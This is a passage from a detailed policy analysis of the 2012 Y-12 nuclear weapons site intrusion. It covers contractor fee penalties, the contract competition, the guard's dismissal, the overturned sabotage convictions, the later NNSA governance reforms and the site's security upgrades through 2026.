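| Fee B&W earned in fiscal 2012 | $35.9 million | 34% |
| Fee available in fiscal 2012 | $60.9 million | 20% |
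| Fees B&W's team proposed for the next contract, lasting up to ten years | $794 million | 1.5% |
| B&W's contract to date, according to the Project On Government Oversight | $9.5 billion | 0.13% |
| Estimated value of the next contract | $22.8 billion | 0.05% |

B&W's fee is a fairer comparison for the penalty than the much larger sums in the last two rows, which mostly pay for wages, materials and construction. Without the deduction B&W would have earned about $48 million, so the intrusion cost it roughly a quarter of a year's profit from the site. That is enough for a company's executives to notice, but B&W still made a healthy profit in the year of the worst security failure in Y-12's history.

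Fines were smaller still. In a separate case about mishandled classified information at Y-12, NNSA (2016) proposed a civil penalty of $240,000 against B&W.

There is some evidence that penalties of this size do not deter much. Livermore's contractor missed out on a similar sum in fiscal 2008, partly because of its failed inspection, yet Y-12's operator still let its cameras stay broken four years later. The Livermore penalty may have prevented failures elsewhere, but nobody can count them.

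B&W's other incentives also worked against good security. NNSA offered it extra fees for cost savings, and B&W reported 389 initiatives worth $63.6 million that year. B&W could also earn a fee if the Argus alarm system, which had drawn technicians away from repairs, was approved by February 7, 2012.

### Did B&W lose the site because of the intrusion?

B&W eventually lost the Y-12 contract, but in a competition that had begun before the intrusion. NNSA wanted one company to run both Y-12 and Pantex, mainly to save money. This chronology relies largely on two rulings by GAO, which audits the government and also hears complaints from losing bidders.

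| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2011 | NNSA opens the competition |
| March 13, 2012 | Deadline for first bids; three teams compete |
| July 28, 2012 | The intrusion, after which NNSA adds guard services to the contract |
| January 8, 2013 | NNSA announces that Consolidated Nuclear Security has won |
| April 29, 2013 | GAO upholds part of the losing teams' protests |
| November 2013 | B&W's team protests after NNSA chooses the same winner again |
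| February 27, 2014 | GAO rejects that protest |

B&W Y-12 was a partnership between Babcock & Wilcox and Bechtel, which competed against each other for the new contract. Babcock & Wilcox bid with URS, Northrop Grumman and Honeywell as Nuclear Production Partners, and Bechtel bid with Lockheed Martin and two smaller companies as Consolidated Nuclear Security. The winning team therefore included one of the two companies responsible for Y-12 on the night of the intrusion.

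NNSA marked both teams down for the intrusion, according to GAO's *Nuclear Production Partners LLC; Integrated Nuclear Production Solutions LLC* (2013). Both received "satisfactory" for past performance, so neither gained an advantage from the intrusion.

The third team, Jacobs and Fluor, had not run Y-12 and was rated "excellent" for its past performance in managing sites. It argued that NNSA should have eliminated Consolidated Nuclear Security because of the "egregious security breach that occurred on Bechtel's watch". GAO disagreed because NNSA had considered 24 relevant earlier contracts and was entitled to judge that team's record as a whole.

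In November 2012, nearly four months after the intrusion, NNSA's evaluation board rated B&W's team above Consolidated Nuclear Security on three factors and below it on none. This is the strongest evidence that the intrusion did not decide the result. NNSA then replaced the official who would make the final choice. The new official raised Consolidated Nuclear Security's ratings on all three factors and selected it eight days after his appointment.

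GAO objected that NNSA had promised to assess whether each team's proposed savings were realistic, but the official had accepted all the savings, including those that NNSA's own specialists considered unreasonable. He admitted that he had not read the specialists' reports.

NNSA reassessed the savings under another official, who also chose Consolidated Nuclear Security. GAO's *Nuclear Production Partners LLC* (2014) reports that he chose the company for its approach to savings, its organisation and its proposed fees, which were $68 million lower than those of B&W's team. He also counted a troubled waste treatment project against URS. NNSA had said publicly that the intrusion received "due consideration" but was not the determining factor, and GAO's account supports that.

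The protests kept B&W at Y-12 for about fourteen extra months. Consolidated Nuclear Security was supposed to take over on May 1, 2013, but GAO upheld the first protests two days earlier. The wait for a final ruling and the four-month transition after it pushed the handover to mid-2014. If B&W kept earning fees at its fiscal 2012 rate, it made about $42 million in those months, more than three times what the intrusion had cost it. The first protest had merit, so protesting was not just a delaying tactic.

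### What the next contract rewarded

Consolidated Nuclear Security promised to save $3.27 billion over ten years. A consultant hired by NNSA had estimated that the merger could save $895 million. The bidders proposed to make most of their savings by employing fewer people, although NNSA required them to maintain effective security.

The new operator could keep part of what it saved. To qualify for an extension after five years, it also had to achieve at least 80 percent of the savings it had promised by the end of the third year. The official who made the second selection thought B&W's team would have to do more to reach its savings target, which could cause "a loss of management focus on security, safety, and mission".

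This was a strange incentive to offer after an intrusion that followed patrol cuts and a shortage of technicians. An operator that protected the site well could still lose the extension if it missed its savings target. Large savings did not necessarily weaken security, since merging two payroll departments, for example, would not affect it. By March 2015 NNSA was reporting $80 million in savings without compulsory job losses, according to *Y-12/Pantex Mgmt. Consolidation Has Already Saved $80M, NNSA Says* (Jacobson, 2015).

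### How credible is the threat of termination?

NNSA showed it was willing to end a contract when it ended WSI's. This was easy because another company was already at the site and could hire the same guards. Replacing the operating contractor was much harder.

Ten companies took part in the competition, but they formed only three teams. If NNSA had excluded both Babcock & Wilcox and Bechtel, and their partners had not regrouped, the team of Jacobs and Fluor would have been the only bidder left. NNSA would have had little bargaining power over fees or anything else. NNSA instead treated the intrusion as one mark against two of the teams, which kept the competition real but made the penalty for failure much weaker.

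The pool of bidders had not grown much by the next competition. NNSA chose a team led by Fluor in November 2021, and teams led by Bechtel and BWX Technologies, the successor to Babcock & Wilcox, protested the decision, as Defense Daily's *Losing Bidders Protest Award of Decade-Long DoE Nuke-Site Management Contract* reports. NNSA later cancelled the award and decided to hold separate competitions for Y-12 and Pantex, leaving Consolidated Nuclear Security in charge of Y-12 in the meantime.

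The direct cost of changing operators is probably a smaller obstacle than the time it takes and the shortage of alternatives. NNSA put the cost of the first competition at $3.3 million. According to Jacobson, GAO objected that this figure left out more than $20 million for the new contractor's work during the transition. Even with that included, the total is about a tenth of a percent of the contract's estimated value.

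Losing the next competition is a larger and more credible threat than immediate termination. The fees that B&W's team failed to win were up to $794 million, or 65 times the deduction for the intrusion, although four companies would have shared them. But the threat works only if poor security reliably hurts a bidder, and in this competition it hurt the winner and the runner-up equally.

NNSA could also refuse to extend a contract, but GAO noted press reports that the agency had recently waived similar conditions for extensions elsewhere. A contractor that expects a waiver has less reason to try to meet the conditions.

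### Managers and federal officials

Darrel Kohlhorst, the plant manager, retired on the day of the show-cause letter. B&W appointed new leaders for its security organisation. In the weeks after the intrusion, the Project On Government Oversight wrote that other B&W and WSI employees had moved to different jobs or retired, and that only Garland had lost his job. WSI later dismissed a second officer, though the reason was his account of the leaked test.

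Members of Congress demanded to know at the September hearings who had been fired, according to Huotari (2012). NNSA reassigned, rather than dismissed, some of its own senior security officials. Michael Turner, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for the weapons programme, welcomed WSI's removal but complained to ExchangeMonitor, "There has been no accountability at the federal level." He had introduced a bill to have the military guard NNSA's sites.

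Steven Erhart was still the federal manager responsible for Y-12 when the activists went on trial in May 2013. It would have been hard to blame him for years of neglect, because his office, which oversaw both Y-12 and Pantex, had existed only since June 2012. Many officials are hard to blame for a slow failure like this one, because those in charge during the intrusion had often inherited the problem and those who made the earlier decisions had left their posts.

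### Kirk Garland

WSI dismissed Garland for failing to take immediate control of the intruders. In his termination notice, the company accused him of "blatant disregard for the situation", according to ExchangeMonitor. Garland said the company also accused him of turning his back while the activists lit a candle. He did not remember doing so, and Megan Rice supported him.

Garland maintained that he had followed his training, and told Oak Ridge Today that he had never been reprimanded. He feared losing his home and was unsure how to pay for his wife's medicine. His union filed a grievance, which went to arbitration. "And I went home to my family, and nobody got killed," he said of the night, in ExchangeMonitor's *Fired Y-12 Security Guard Still Fighting for Reinstatement*. By then he was working at a state prison.

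Garland returned to Y-12 in April 2014 for a six-hour arbitration meeting, according to the Associated Press (2014). He lost his final appeal for reinstatement that August, as ExchangeMonitor's *Fired Y-12 Guard Loses Final Appeal for Reinstatement* (2014) reports.

If the inspector general's account of Garland's conduct is right, WSI had grounds to dismiss him. But his dismissal was a poor response to the security failure, because he arrived after the activists had reached the wall and could not have kept them away from it. Punishing the first guard to arrive might make the next one quicker to draw a gun, but it gives nobody a reason to fix a camera. It could even teach guards that answering an alarm is riskier for their careers than ignoring it.

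### The sabotage case

Prosecutors first charged the activists with trespassing, a misdemeanour, and with damaging government property. When the three refused to plead guilty, prosecutors replaced the trespassing charge with a sabotage charge for the same intrusion. Sabotage carries up to 20 years in prison.

The trial began with jury selection in Knoxville on May 6, 2013. The jury convicted all three activists on both counts. In February 2014 Judge Amul Thapar sentenced Michael Walli and Greg Boertje-Obed to 62 months in prison and Rice to 35 months. The physical damage came to about $8,000.

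On May 8, 2015, the Sixth Circuit overturned the activists' sabotage convictions by two votes to one and upheld those for property damage. The Sabotage Act applies only to someone who acts "with intent to injure, interfere with, or obstruct the national defense". Judge Raymond Kethledge, writing for the majority, accepted that prosecutors could prove this intent by showing either that the activists consciously wanted to interfere with the national defense or that they knew their actions were practically certain to do so.

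The case then depended on the meaning of "the national defense", which the majority defined as the country's capacity to wage war and defend against attack. Delaying a shipment or cutting a fence was not enough unless it affected that capacity. Kethledge gave the example that slashing the tyres of an F-15 fighter is sabotage at a base in Alaska but not in a museum.

The only weapons at Y-12 were those of its guards. The government did not claim that even the 15-day shutdown after the intrusion had affected the nuclear arsenal, and it used much of that time to investigate its own security failures. Prosecutors argued that the activists had diverted the guards from their duties. Kethledge answered that "responding to intrusions is what guards do".

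Prosecutors also pointed to the activists' own words, such as Rice's statement that they had come to "begin the work of disarmament". The majority treated disarmament as their motive, the distant goal that led them to act, and protest as their intent, what they were immediately trying to do at the building. Kethledge contrasted the activists with those in an earlier case who had attacked the lid of a missile silo with a jackhammer, hoping to reach and disable the missile.

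Judge Danny Boggs dissented. He thought a reasonable jury could find that the three wanted to obstruct weapons production, even if they had little chance of succeeding. Walli had testified that he wanted "all the criminal activities to stop", by which he meant the work at Y-12. Boggs also argued that the law did not require any particular amount of interference. He said that destroying a pallet of artillery shells at a factory would be sabotage even if the army had plenty of others.

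The majority had the better reading, because otherwise almost any disruptive protest at a defence plant could become sabotage if the protesters said they opposed its work. Painting a wall, unlike destroying shells, does not deprive the army of anything it could fire. Boggs was right, however, that a hopeless attempt can still be intentional, and the majority's line between motive and intent is a fine one.

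The court also ordered new sentences for the property convictions, expecting the recommended terms to be much shorter than the time the three had already served. They left prison later that month.

Long prison sentences might discourage some protesters, especially people with jobs and young children. They were unlikely to deter these three, who had expected arrest and accepted that guards might shoot them. They would do even less to deter the attackers described in DOE's threat standard, who are willing to die.

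## 2012 to 2019: governance reviews and the reversal of the reforms

Y-12's guards had a new employer within months of the intrusion, and the site had a new operating contractor by 2014. Neither change fixed the federal oversight that investigators had also blamed. Over the next several years, a series of review groups advised NNSA on how to supervise its sites. Some wanted federal officials to check the contractors' work more closely, while others thought federal checking was already so intrusive that it was damaging the work.

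### The Security Task Force

The head of NNSA set up Sandra Finan's Security Task Force in August 2012 to recommend how the agency should organise its own security staff and how those staff should assess the contractors.

Her main finding was that nobody could tell who was in charge. Deputy Energy Secretary Daniel Poneman gave the House Committee on Energy and Commerce an example in March 2013. NNSA's headquarters security office was supposed to set policy, but it had also been acting as though it managed the sites, which already answered to someone else. The task force concluded that the federal organisation was "incapable of performing effective security performance assessment".

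Finan recommended a single chain of command from the head of NNSA down to each site, and three layers of checking:

1. The contractor assesses its own security and reports what it finds.
2. A team from NNSA headquarters, with no ties to the site, tests whether the contractor's account is right.
3. The Office of Health, Safety and Security, which is outside NNSA, inspects independently.

NNSA had no headquarters team of this kind. It relied on its field offices, whose staff Finan considered too close to the sites to be good critics.

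The task force wanted NNSA to write a security "road map" before doing anything else. The road map would state the security programme's goals and how NNSA would meet them and monitor progress. It would also incorporate other reviewers' recommendations.

NNSA's history explains why the task force wanted a plan first. *Modernizing the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (Trimble, 2013), testimony from a GAO director, compared GAO's 2003 findings with the task force's. Ten years apart, both groups had found unclear responsibilities, weak assessment of the sites, weak oversight of contractors and too few qualified staff. Finan told Congress that officials had responded to each earlier report by doing just enough to close the finding. For example, they might move one or two people into an understaffed office, which created a shortage elsewhere.

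### Who should employ the guards?

In October 2012, Energy Secretary Steven Chu asked three outside experts which management arrangement would best protect DOE's Category I sites. They had about seven weeks, and each wrote his own letter. The House Energy and Commerce Committee (2013) printed the letters in its hearing record.

Norman Augustine, a former head of the defence company Lockheed Martin, blamed the intrusion on "a pervasive culture of tolerating the intolerable and accepting the unacceptable." He thought the management structure had contributed but was not the root cause. Y-12 reportedly had sixty compensatory measures in place, but he thought many of them did not really compensate for the broken equipment. Guards could practise their shooting just before a marksmanship test. Some officials also saw no point in testing broken equipment and postponed tests until it was working,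 so the tests could not show how often equipment failed.

Augustine and C. Donald Alston, the retired Air Force general, both compared several ways of employing the guards.

| Arrangement | Augustine's ranking | Alston's view |
|---|---|---|
| Federal civilian guards | 1 | Most attractive |
| A separate security company that also runs the alarms and cameras | 2 | Not among his options |
| The operating contractor employs the guards and runs the equipment | 3 | Clearest unity of command |
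| A separate guard company, with the operating contractor keeping the equipment, as at Y-12 before the intrusion | 4, "undesirable" | Mixed record where the guard company is a subcontractor |
| Soldiers | 5, "unacceptable" | Least attractive |

Strikes were a large part of the case for federal guards. Augustine found it incomprehensible that people protecting a Category I site could strike. He also distrusted the plans for replacement guards, because as many as three sites had entered union negotiations at about the same time. There was a precedent for federal guards at DOE, which already used federal officers to protect nuclear weapons and materials in transit.

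Alston admitted that federal guards would create a new division between the guards and the company running the plant. To address this, Augustine proposed giving the federal force its own alarms and cameras, so that the guards who depended on the cameras could get them repaired.

The third expert, Richard Meserve, concluded in a letter quoted in POGO's *Experts* that federalisation would be difficult and expensive and was probably not warranted unless less drastic changes failed. POGO complained that he had just listed its advantages, including shorter chains of command and an end to strikes. But Meserve could accept all of those and still doubt that they were worth the disruption. DOE kept its contractor guards, and the failures at Y-12 give his side some support, because the federal officials there had known about the broken equipment and had not insisted on repairs.

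The experts agreed more about headquarters. Alston and Meserve both struggled to tell from DOE's organisation charts who had authority over security. Savannah River's nuclear material could have different protection standards from NNSA's because the site belonged to DOE's cleanup office. "The category of material should drive security requirements, not the organizational chart," Alston wrote. Augustine pointed out that DOE had abandoned separate contracts for guards and operations at Y-12 but kept them at Savannah River, which used the same guard company.

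According to POGO, Augustine was the only one of the three to ask for a new review of the threat standard. He had heard that the standard was five years old, and he wanted intelligence and special operations specialists to help.

### Too much oversight or too little

Finan told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in March 2013 that the problems she found came from a lack of oversight "at every level", and that excessive oversight had caused none of them. Henry Waxman, the committee's senior Democrat, agreed. The year before, the House had passed a defence bill that would have removed DOE's authority over some NNSA sites, and Waxman said this made no sense after Y-12. The provision did not become law.

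Two months before that hearing, the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit body that advises governments on management, published a study of DOE's laboratories. According to GAO, the academy in that study and the National Research Council in another both raised concerns that federal oversight was excessive and that burdensome rules had harmed the laboratories' scientific work.

Congress had meanwhile created a 12-member advisory panel to examine how the whole nuclear weapons enterprise was governed. Augustine led it with Richard Mies, the retired admiral who had reviewed NNSA's security in 2005. The House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Report of the Advisory Panel* (2015) records their testimony of March 2014, in which Augustine said the experiment of making NNSA semiautonomous "has failed".

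Mies described five underlying problems:

- National leaders had lost interest in nuclear weapons after the Cold War.
- The division of powers between DOE and NNSA confused everyone's authority.
- Both organisations were badly managed, and too many people could stop essential work.
- NNSA and its contractors no longer trusted each other.
- NNSA and its customers, mainly the Defense Department, had no affordable joint plan.

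Mies said that the old partnership with the contractors had become "adversarial". In his view, the way NNSA set fees and wrote contracts encouraged officials to check individual transactions for compliance, when they should have been setting performance standards. He said relations had improved at the Kansas City Plant, where NNSA had first tried lighter oversight.

The two sides agreed about a good deal, although this sounds like the opposite of Finan's advice. Finan also thought the paperwork was a burden, and said NNSA had produced so much that officials could no longer see how well security was working. Augustine had written in his 2012 letter, "What is needed is not more inspections but better inspections." Even Poneman defended his 2010 reforms as an attempt to stop ticking boxes and return to testing performance.

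Finan and Alston disagreed mainly about what should replace it. Finan wanted federal inspectors from outside the site. Alston accepted the need for inspectors but worried about depending on them, because an organisation that needs outsiders to tell it how ready it is may not be able to recognise its own failures. He wanted the head of NNSA always to be able to say how ready the site was that day and how ready it would be in six months, and to answer "how do we know?" in both cases.

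Alston's approach is better if the site's own information is honest and complete. At Y-12 it was neither, so Finan had the stronger case in the short term. The 2009 to 2012 reforms had cut back outside inspections before NNSA knew whether the contractors' systems could replace them.

The reviewers had also studied different work. The Augustine and Mies panel mainly examined whether NNSA could deliver weapons and buildings on time and within budget, and the studies of the laboratories were about science. A site can have too many offices approving its experiments and nobody checking whether its fence alarms work. NNSA could sensibly reduce its checks on the experiments and increase them on the alarms. It had set out much the same approach in its 2011 oversight policy, but its officials at Y-12 had not acted on it.

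### Should NNSA return to DOE?

The advisory panel eventually recommended folding NNSA back into DOE. Tabirian reports in *Lawmakers Revisit Advisory Panel Recommendation to Integrate NNSA Into DOE* that House members were still considering the idea with the panel's chairmen at a later hearing. Congress left NNSA semiautonomous.

Other witnesses had been less sure that NNSA's legal status was the problem. Alston told the March 2013 hearing that the sites could look past NNSA to other DOE offices that controlled parts of security policy, so NNSA was never solely accountable for a failure. Meserve thought that either an autonomous NNSA or the existing arrangement could work if it was clear who was responsible for what. David Trimble of GAO doubted that simply changing the structure would solve much. He thought NNSA needed a change of culture and years of sustained effort, neither of which required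 a new structure.

Augustine and Mies partly agreed with him. They told Congress that the fundamental problems were more cultural than organisational, and that reorganising was the easy part.

### What NNSA did with the advice

NNSA started with the easy part. GAO reviewed the agency's response in May 2014.

| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| Restore DOE's security directives in place of NNSA's Policy Letters | NNSA told sites in December 2012 to study the costs and other effects, and later to prepare plans; in March 2014 they were at different stages |
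| Start inspections by NNSA's headquarters security office | Began in 2013, then stopped |
| Divide headquarters security between two offices | Took effect in July 2013 |
| Return headquarters security to one office | Announced in September 2013; took effect in February 2014 |
| Write the road map | Not done before either reorganisation |

The first reorganisation followed the task force's advice. A new office took over running the security programme, while the existing security office concentrated on inspecting sites and writing NNSA's own policies. This created the missing layer of inspection. A new acting head of NNSA then returned the programme to the existing security office, and that office began winding down its inspections.

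The new acting head had some good arguments. Putting fewer headquarters offices in charge of security could clarify authority, and the law that created NNSA gave the chief of the security office a role in running the programme. Some officials told GAO that the final arrangement might work better. But NNSA had justified both reorganisations as ways of clarifying who was in charge, and the second left it without the inspections that Finan had wanted. Oversight then relied on the contractors' assessments, the field offices and DOE's independent inspectors, much as it had before the intrusion.

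Withdrawing the Policy Letters took longer than reorganising headquarters because the letters were part of the contracts. Fifteen months after NNSA told the sites to study the change, they were still writing DOE's directives back into those contracts. The reversal returned the sites to DOE's authority but did not restore all of DOE's old rules. DOE had replaced its own manuals on physical protection and classified information in June 2011, and had dropped some of the same requirements as NNSA, including the individual tracking of certain "secret" electronic media.

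DOE's security office halted its draft revision of the threat policy after the intrusion and had still not issued a new version by March 2014.

Daily oversight changed less. In March 2013, Joe Barton asked Poneman whether "eyes on, hands off" oversight was gone. Poneman answered yes, and said it "would never work". A year later, GAO found that the practices people associated with the phrase had generally continued, with some adjustments. Federal officials still watched contractors inspect themselves and relied on contractor assurance systems. NNSA had also removed data on various performance measures from the sites' quarterly reports while it reconsidered what to measure. There was a case for dropping the data, which had been misleading at Y-12, but doing so left headquarters with even less information until it found better measures.

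### The missing road map

Finan told Congress in March 2013 that all her recommendations were being carried out when she left NNSA. GAO's later findings make that look optimistic. NNSA had begun reorganising without the road map the task force had put first, and GAO saw no clear evidence that one was guiding NNSA's decisions. A December 2013 memorandum set out how the headquarters office would be arranged, but not what the security programme should achieve or how NNSA would judge its progress.

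GAO warned that NNSA risked another short-lived or ineffective response to problems that reviewers had been reporting for more than a decade. Some NNSA officials called the period after the intrusion "chaotic" or "dysfunctional". The head of NNSA and the chief of its security office had both left, and a succession of acting officials filled some senior posts. People at several sites said they heard from headquarters far less often, although they could still do their work.

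In NNSA's defence, Congress was demanding quick action, and Augustine had advised making changes fast. A road map can also become one more document that officials write to close a finding.

Alston's experience suggests how a plan could have helped. He had written a road map for the Air Force after its serious failures with nuclear weapons. The Air Force also set up a board of senior leaders who met every quarter to discuss nuclear problems, even after public attention had faded. If NNSA had had a similar plan and board, an acting head would at least have had to explain why the agency no longer needed its new inspections.

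NNSA accepted GAO's recommendation and expected to finish a road map by the end of 2014.

### Contractors' data after Y-12

GAO returned to the contractor assurance systems in May 2015, almost three years after Y-12's system had failed to prompt repairs. It surveyed all seven NNSA field offices and found that they still had no common way of deciding whether to trust a contractor's data. Five had complete procedures for judging a system's maturity, but the steps and rating scales differed. The other two had no such procedures.

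Federal officials at two sites could therefore look at the same repair record and disagree about whether to inspect more or less. Headquarters could not tell whether a high rating meant the same thing at different sites, although some variation is reasonable because the sites do different work.

NNSA designed a process for checking each field office's approach to oversight, then ended it after deciding it was ineffective. That may well have been right, since in earlier reviews NNSA had approved Y-12's system without checking whether it worked. GAO objected that NNSA had not replaced the process.

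Yearly evaluations set contractors' fees, which totaled hundreds of millions of dollars. NNSA's 2013 handbook for these evaluations also did not explain how officials should use information from the assurance systems, or how much weight to give it. Some field offices had written their own procedures, but GAO found them too vague.

Officials could also overrule the result. For fiscal 2012, the year of the intrusion, two contractors initially scored too low to qualify for extensions. The NNSA official who made the final decision raised one contractor's score and waived the minimum for the other.

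Field offices also worried that if they lacked staff with the right skills, they would have to rely on the contractors' data without being able to tell whether it was sound. In 2013 they asked headquarters to study how many staff they needed. Headquarters began the study but never finished it, and by 2015 the figures were too old to use. GAO recommended clear guidance, a new way of checking whether oversight worked, and a proper study of staffing, and NNSA agreed to all three.

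### Evidence of improvement

The clearest improvement was in repairs. Poneman told Congress in March 2013 that all of Y-12's cameras were working and that repairs took 6.5 hours on average. Key cameras had previously stayed broken for months. Y-12 had adopted the practice of quick repairs from Pantex and brought in some of its experts, which suggests that Y-12 could have sped up repairs years earlier without a new law or a new threat standard.

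The figure came only eight months after the intrusion, when the cameras were still getting close attention. Diana DeGette, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, described a recurring pattern in which NNSA responded aggressively to an incident, time passed without another, the laboratories complained about paperwork, officials relaxed the rules, and something else went wrong. A fast repair in 2013 could not show whether NNSA had broken that pattern.

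NNSA also rewrote its contracts so that an operator could not earn full credit for its nuclear weapons work unless it met its safety and security goals. This was potentially more lasting than a reorganisation because it would survive a change of officials. But it still depended on measuring security accurately, and GAO's 2015 findings gave little reason for confidence that this would happen.

Congress later asked the National Academies and the National Academy of Public Administration to track governance reform at NNSA over several years. In their first report, in 2017, they called for a more complete plan for change and better ways of measuring whether it was working. They studied the management of the whole weapons enterprise, so their reports offer little evidence on whether guards at a particular site could stop an attack.

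## 2014 to 2026: the later threat standard and weapons-site security now

DOE Order 470.3C replaced the Graded Security Protection policy in November 2016. It is as secret as the 2008 policy was. The public has only its title, its dates and a few slides that DOE officials prepared for contractors. The slides show two later rounds of changes.

| Date | Version | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| November 23, 2016 | Order 470.3C | Cancels the 2008 policy and restores the name design basis threat |
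| September 9, 2020 | Change 1 | Adds a drone scenario, sets thresholds for chemical and radiological harm, clarifies how insider programmes apply |
| February 23, 2024 | Change 2 | Planned topics included drones, vehicle bombs, weapons transport and who accepts risk |

The directives portal entry for the Department of Energy's *DOE O 470.3C Chg 2 (LtdChg), Design Basis Threat (DBT)* (2024) gives no deadline for sites to comply, though the classified text may. GAO had found that the 2008 policy had no deadline. Outsiders cannot tell whether DOE later set one, or whether it raised or lowered the assumed number of attackers in 2016.

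In August 2026, DOE's main security order still named Order 470.3 as NNSA's planning baseline. It did not specify a version, so DOE may have amended Order 470.3 again since 2024. Even so, contractors have a more stable standard to plan for than they did under the standards of 2003 and 2004.

DOE had meanwhile separated the writing of the standard from the inspections, so inspectors no longer have to criticise rules their own office wrote. When it reorganised the Office of Health, Safety and Security in 2014, it assigned policy to a new Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security and inspections to what became the Office of Enterprise Assessments.

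### Drones, chemicals and insiders

Drones were the most obvious gap in the 2016 version. According to Oak Ridge Today, DOE's inspector general recommended that the department assess how serious the drone threat was and update its security controls accordingly. DOE agreed and said Change 1 would address drones. DOE slides from April 2021 confirm that Change 1 added a drone scenario. *Security Policy Updates* (Hojnacke, 2023) listed a further "standalone" drone scenario among the plans for Change 2. DOE hoped to issue Change 2 that November but issued it three months late.

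NNSA was still buying equipment to meet this threat in 2026. In July it awarded a noncompetitive contract for mobile counter-drone platforms, according to *Kratos Secures Potential $156M DOE Solar Shield C-UAS Contract* (Edwards, 2026). The contract is worth up to $156 million, but NNSA may spend much less.

Change 1 also seems to have fixed one of the weakest parts of the 2003 standard, which had required sites to protect chemicals to "industry standards" that did not exist. DOE now set department-wide thresholds for chemical releases, on and off site, and for radiological consequences. Unless a classified version had filled the gap earlier, inspectors had gone 17 years without a chemical rule specific enough for a contractor to fail.

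The 2021 slides mention a "Graded Threat Axis" and number the protected assets up to at least level 6, compared with five levels in the 2003 standard. So the standard was still graded after it returned to its old name.

DOE addresses insider threats partly through a separate order, *Insider Threat Program* (2024), which covers espionage, sabotage, leaks and workplace violence by federal and contractor employees.

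### Computer security

The same weaknesses in delegated oversight appeared in computer security. In September 2022 GAO reported that NNSA and its contractors had not fully adopted six basic practices for managing cybersecurity risk. Adoption lagged most in operational technology, the computers that control manufacturing equipment and building systems. NNSA had not fully adopted any of the six practices for these systems and was still writing guidance for its contractors.

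GAO also found that three of the seven contractors did not think their contracts obliged them to oversee their subcontractors' cybersecurity, although NNSA required it. Federal officials at Y-12 had similarly underestimated their written oversight duties in 2012, believing that they could not press the contractor for repairs.

DOE has responded to the general problem by allowing more local judgement. Its cybersecurity order (2024) lets each part of the department tailor its defences and calls for "delegating risk management to the lowest appropriate level". This makes some sense, since the people who run a machine usually know best what would happen if it failed. But it works only if somebody at that level has the skill to judge the risk and somebody above them checks the judgement.

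Y-12 had made modest progress by the end of fiscal 2025, according to NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025), its yearly rating of the site's operating contractor. The contractor had reached the first milestone in its plan for managing cyber risk, which was to define the framework's structure. It completed 30 of 33 information technology tasks. One of the three it missed concerned tools that stop sensitive data from leaving the network. Its applications for permission to run new computer systems were often incomplete, which made the risks harder to assess and delayed some of the systems.

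The contractor also tested a wireless network in the uranium storage building by taking inventory with a hand scanner. The test used no classified data. NNSA reported that the encryption and the monitoring for intruders worked. It had not yet decided whether to install such a system permanently.

### Y-12's new perimeter

The security upgrade under way on the night of the intrusion finished in 2014. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General assessed the result in *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015). In a passage that POGO quotes, the inspector general found that Y-12 had "achieved all baseline requirements" but urged NNSA to "aggressively develop and fully implement a plan" for the remaining security goals. The baseline covered only the items promised under the project, so Y-12 could deliver all of them and still have the extra false alarms that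 came with its new monitoring system.

Some of the project's goals were much older than the project. In June 2004, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General recommended a single framework for the department's personnel security and access control systems.

A larger change, shrinking Y-12's high-security area, took until 2026. Soon after the intrusion, a Y-12 security update quoted by Oak Ridge Today listed this plan along with a redesigned central alarm station and a longer boundary fence. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Reducing Top-Security Footprint Around Y-12* (2021) reports that work on the smaller perimeter began in April 2021, at a price of $160 million. The Y-12 National Security Complex's *Major construction concludes on West End Protected Area Reduction Project at Y-12* reports that the price was $260 million by the time major construction ended on February 24, 2026.

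The project built a new entry post and six new sections of fence with sensors and alarm assessment, and renovated three existing sections. It removed about 70 acres from the protected area, according to NNSA's *The West End Protected Area Reduction Project is Complete* (2026). GAO measured the area at 154 acres in 2008, so the project cut it by nearly half. The smaller area should give guards less ground to watch, and may also leave less equipment to maintain.

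NNSA expects the change to save $300 million to $500 million, mostly because workers will no longer need security clearances to demolish the old buildings now outside the fence. Savings at the low end would barely cover the cost of the change, and any savings depend on DOE paying for the demolition. In its 2025 evaluation, NNSA blamed the overrun on the contractor's cost estimates and project management. Federal officials removed some of the planned work to contain the overrun.

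NNSA's announcement does not give the new sensors' false-alarm rate, which would be the most useful figure for judging whether guards at Y-12 can take alarms seriously again.

### Who runs and guards the site

Consolidated Nuclear Security still runs Y-12 and employs its guards. The Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026) lists the company's owners as Bechtel, Leidos, ATK Launch Systems and SOC, and gives September 30, 2027 as the end date of the company's contract.

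NNSA tried to replace the company years ago. To qualify for its next extension, the company had to earn at least 80 percent of its available fee for fiscal 2019, and it earned about 70 percent. ExchangeMonitor reports that NNSA then declined to use the remaining options, so that the contract would end in September 2021. But the next competition failed after bid protests and a cancelled award. *NNSA to extend most expiring contracts, starting with Y-12* (Leone, 2024) reports that NNSA announced an extension to 2027 in February 2024. Although NNSA enforced the fee condition, no replacement was ready, so the company will have stayed at least six years past the planned end date.

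NNSA has also undone the merger of Y-12 and Pantex, which was expected to save billions. Pantex has had a separate operating contractor since 2024, although SOC belongs to the contractor groups at both sites. For fiscal 2025, NNSA offered Consolidated Nuclear Security up to $16.1 million for separating the two sites, and the company finished a year early.

The guards are still unionised contractor employees, not the federal force that Norman Augustine wanted. DOE requires each contractor to have an approved plan for a work stoppage, such as a strike.

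### The latest evaluation

Consolidated Nuclear Security earned an overall rating of "excellent" for fiscal 2025 and 92 percent of its award fee. NNSA praised it for keeping security effective while staying within its budget target and making the guard force more efficient. Before the July 2012 intrusion, when NNSA was relying on the contractors' own reports, it had admired a similar combination of security and savings at Y-12.

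This time there was better evidence. DOE's independent inspectors ran 18 tests at short notice and reported no problems. They planned and carried out the tests with the contractor's trusted agents, and a written test had leaked to Y-12's guards in 2012 through the same kind of arrangement. This does not discredit the results, because somebody at the site has to know about an exercise in advance, at least to keep guards from shooting a mock intruder. But the results would be more convincing if NNSA described how it had kept the tests secret.

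The evaluation also credits the contractor with "effective responses" to unauthorised entries during the year. It does not give the number of entries or explain how far anyone got.

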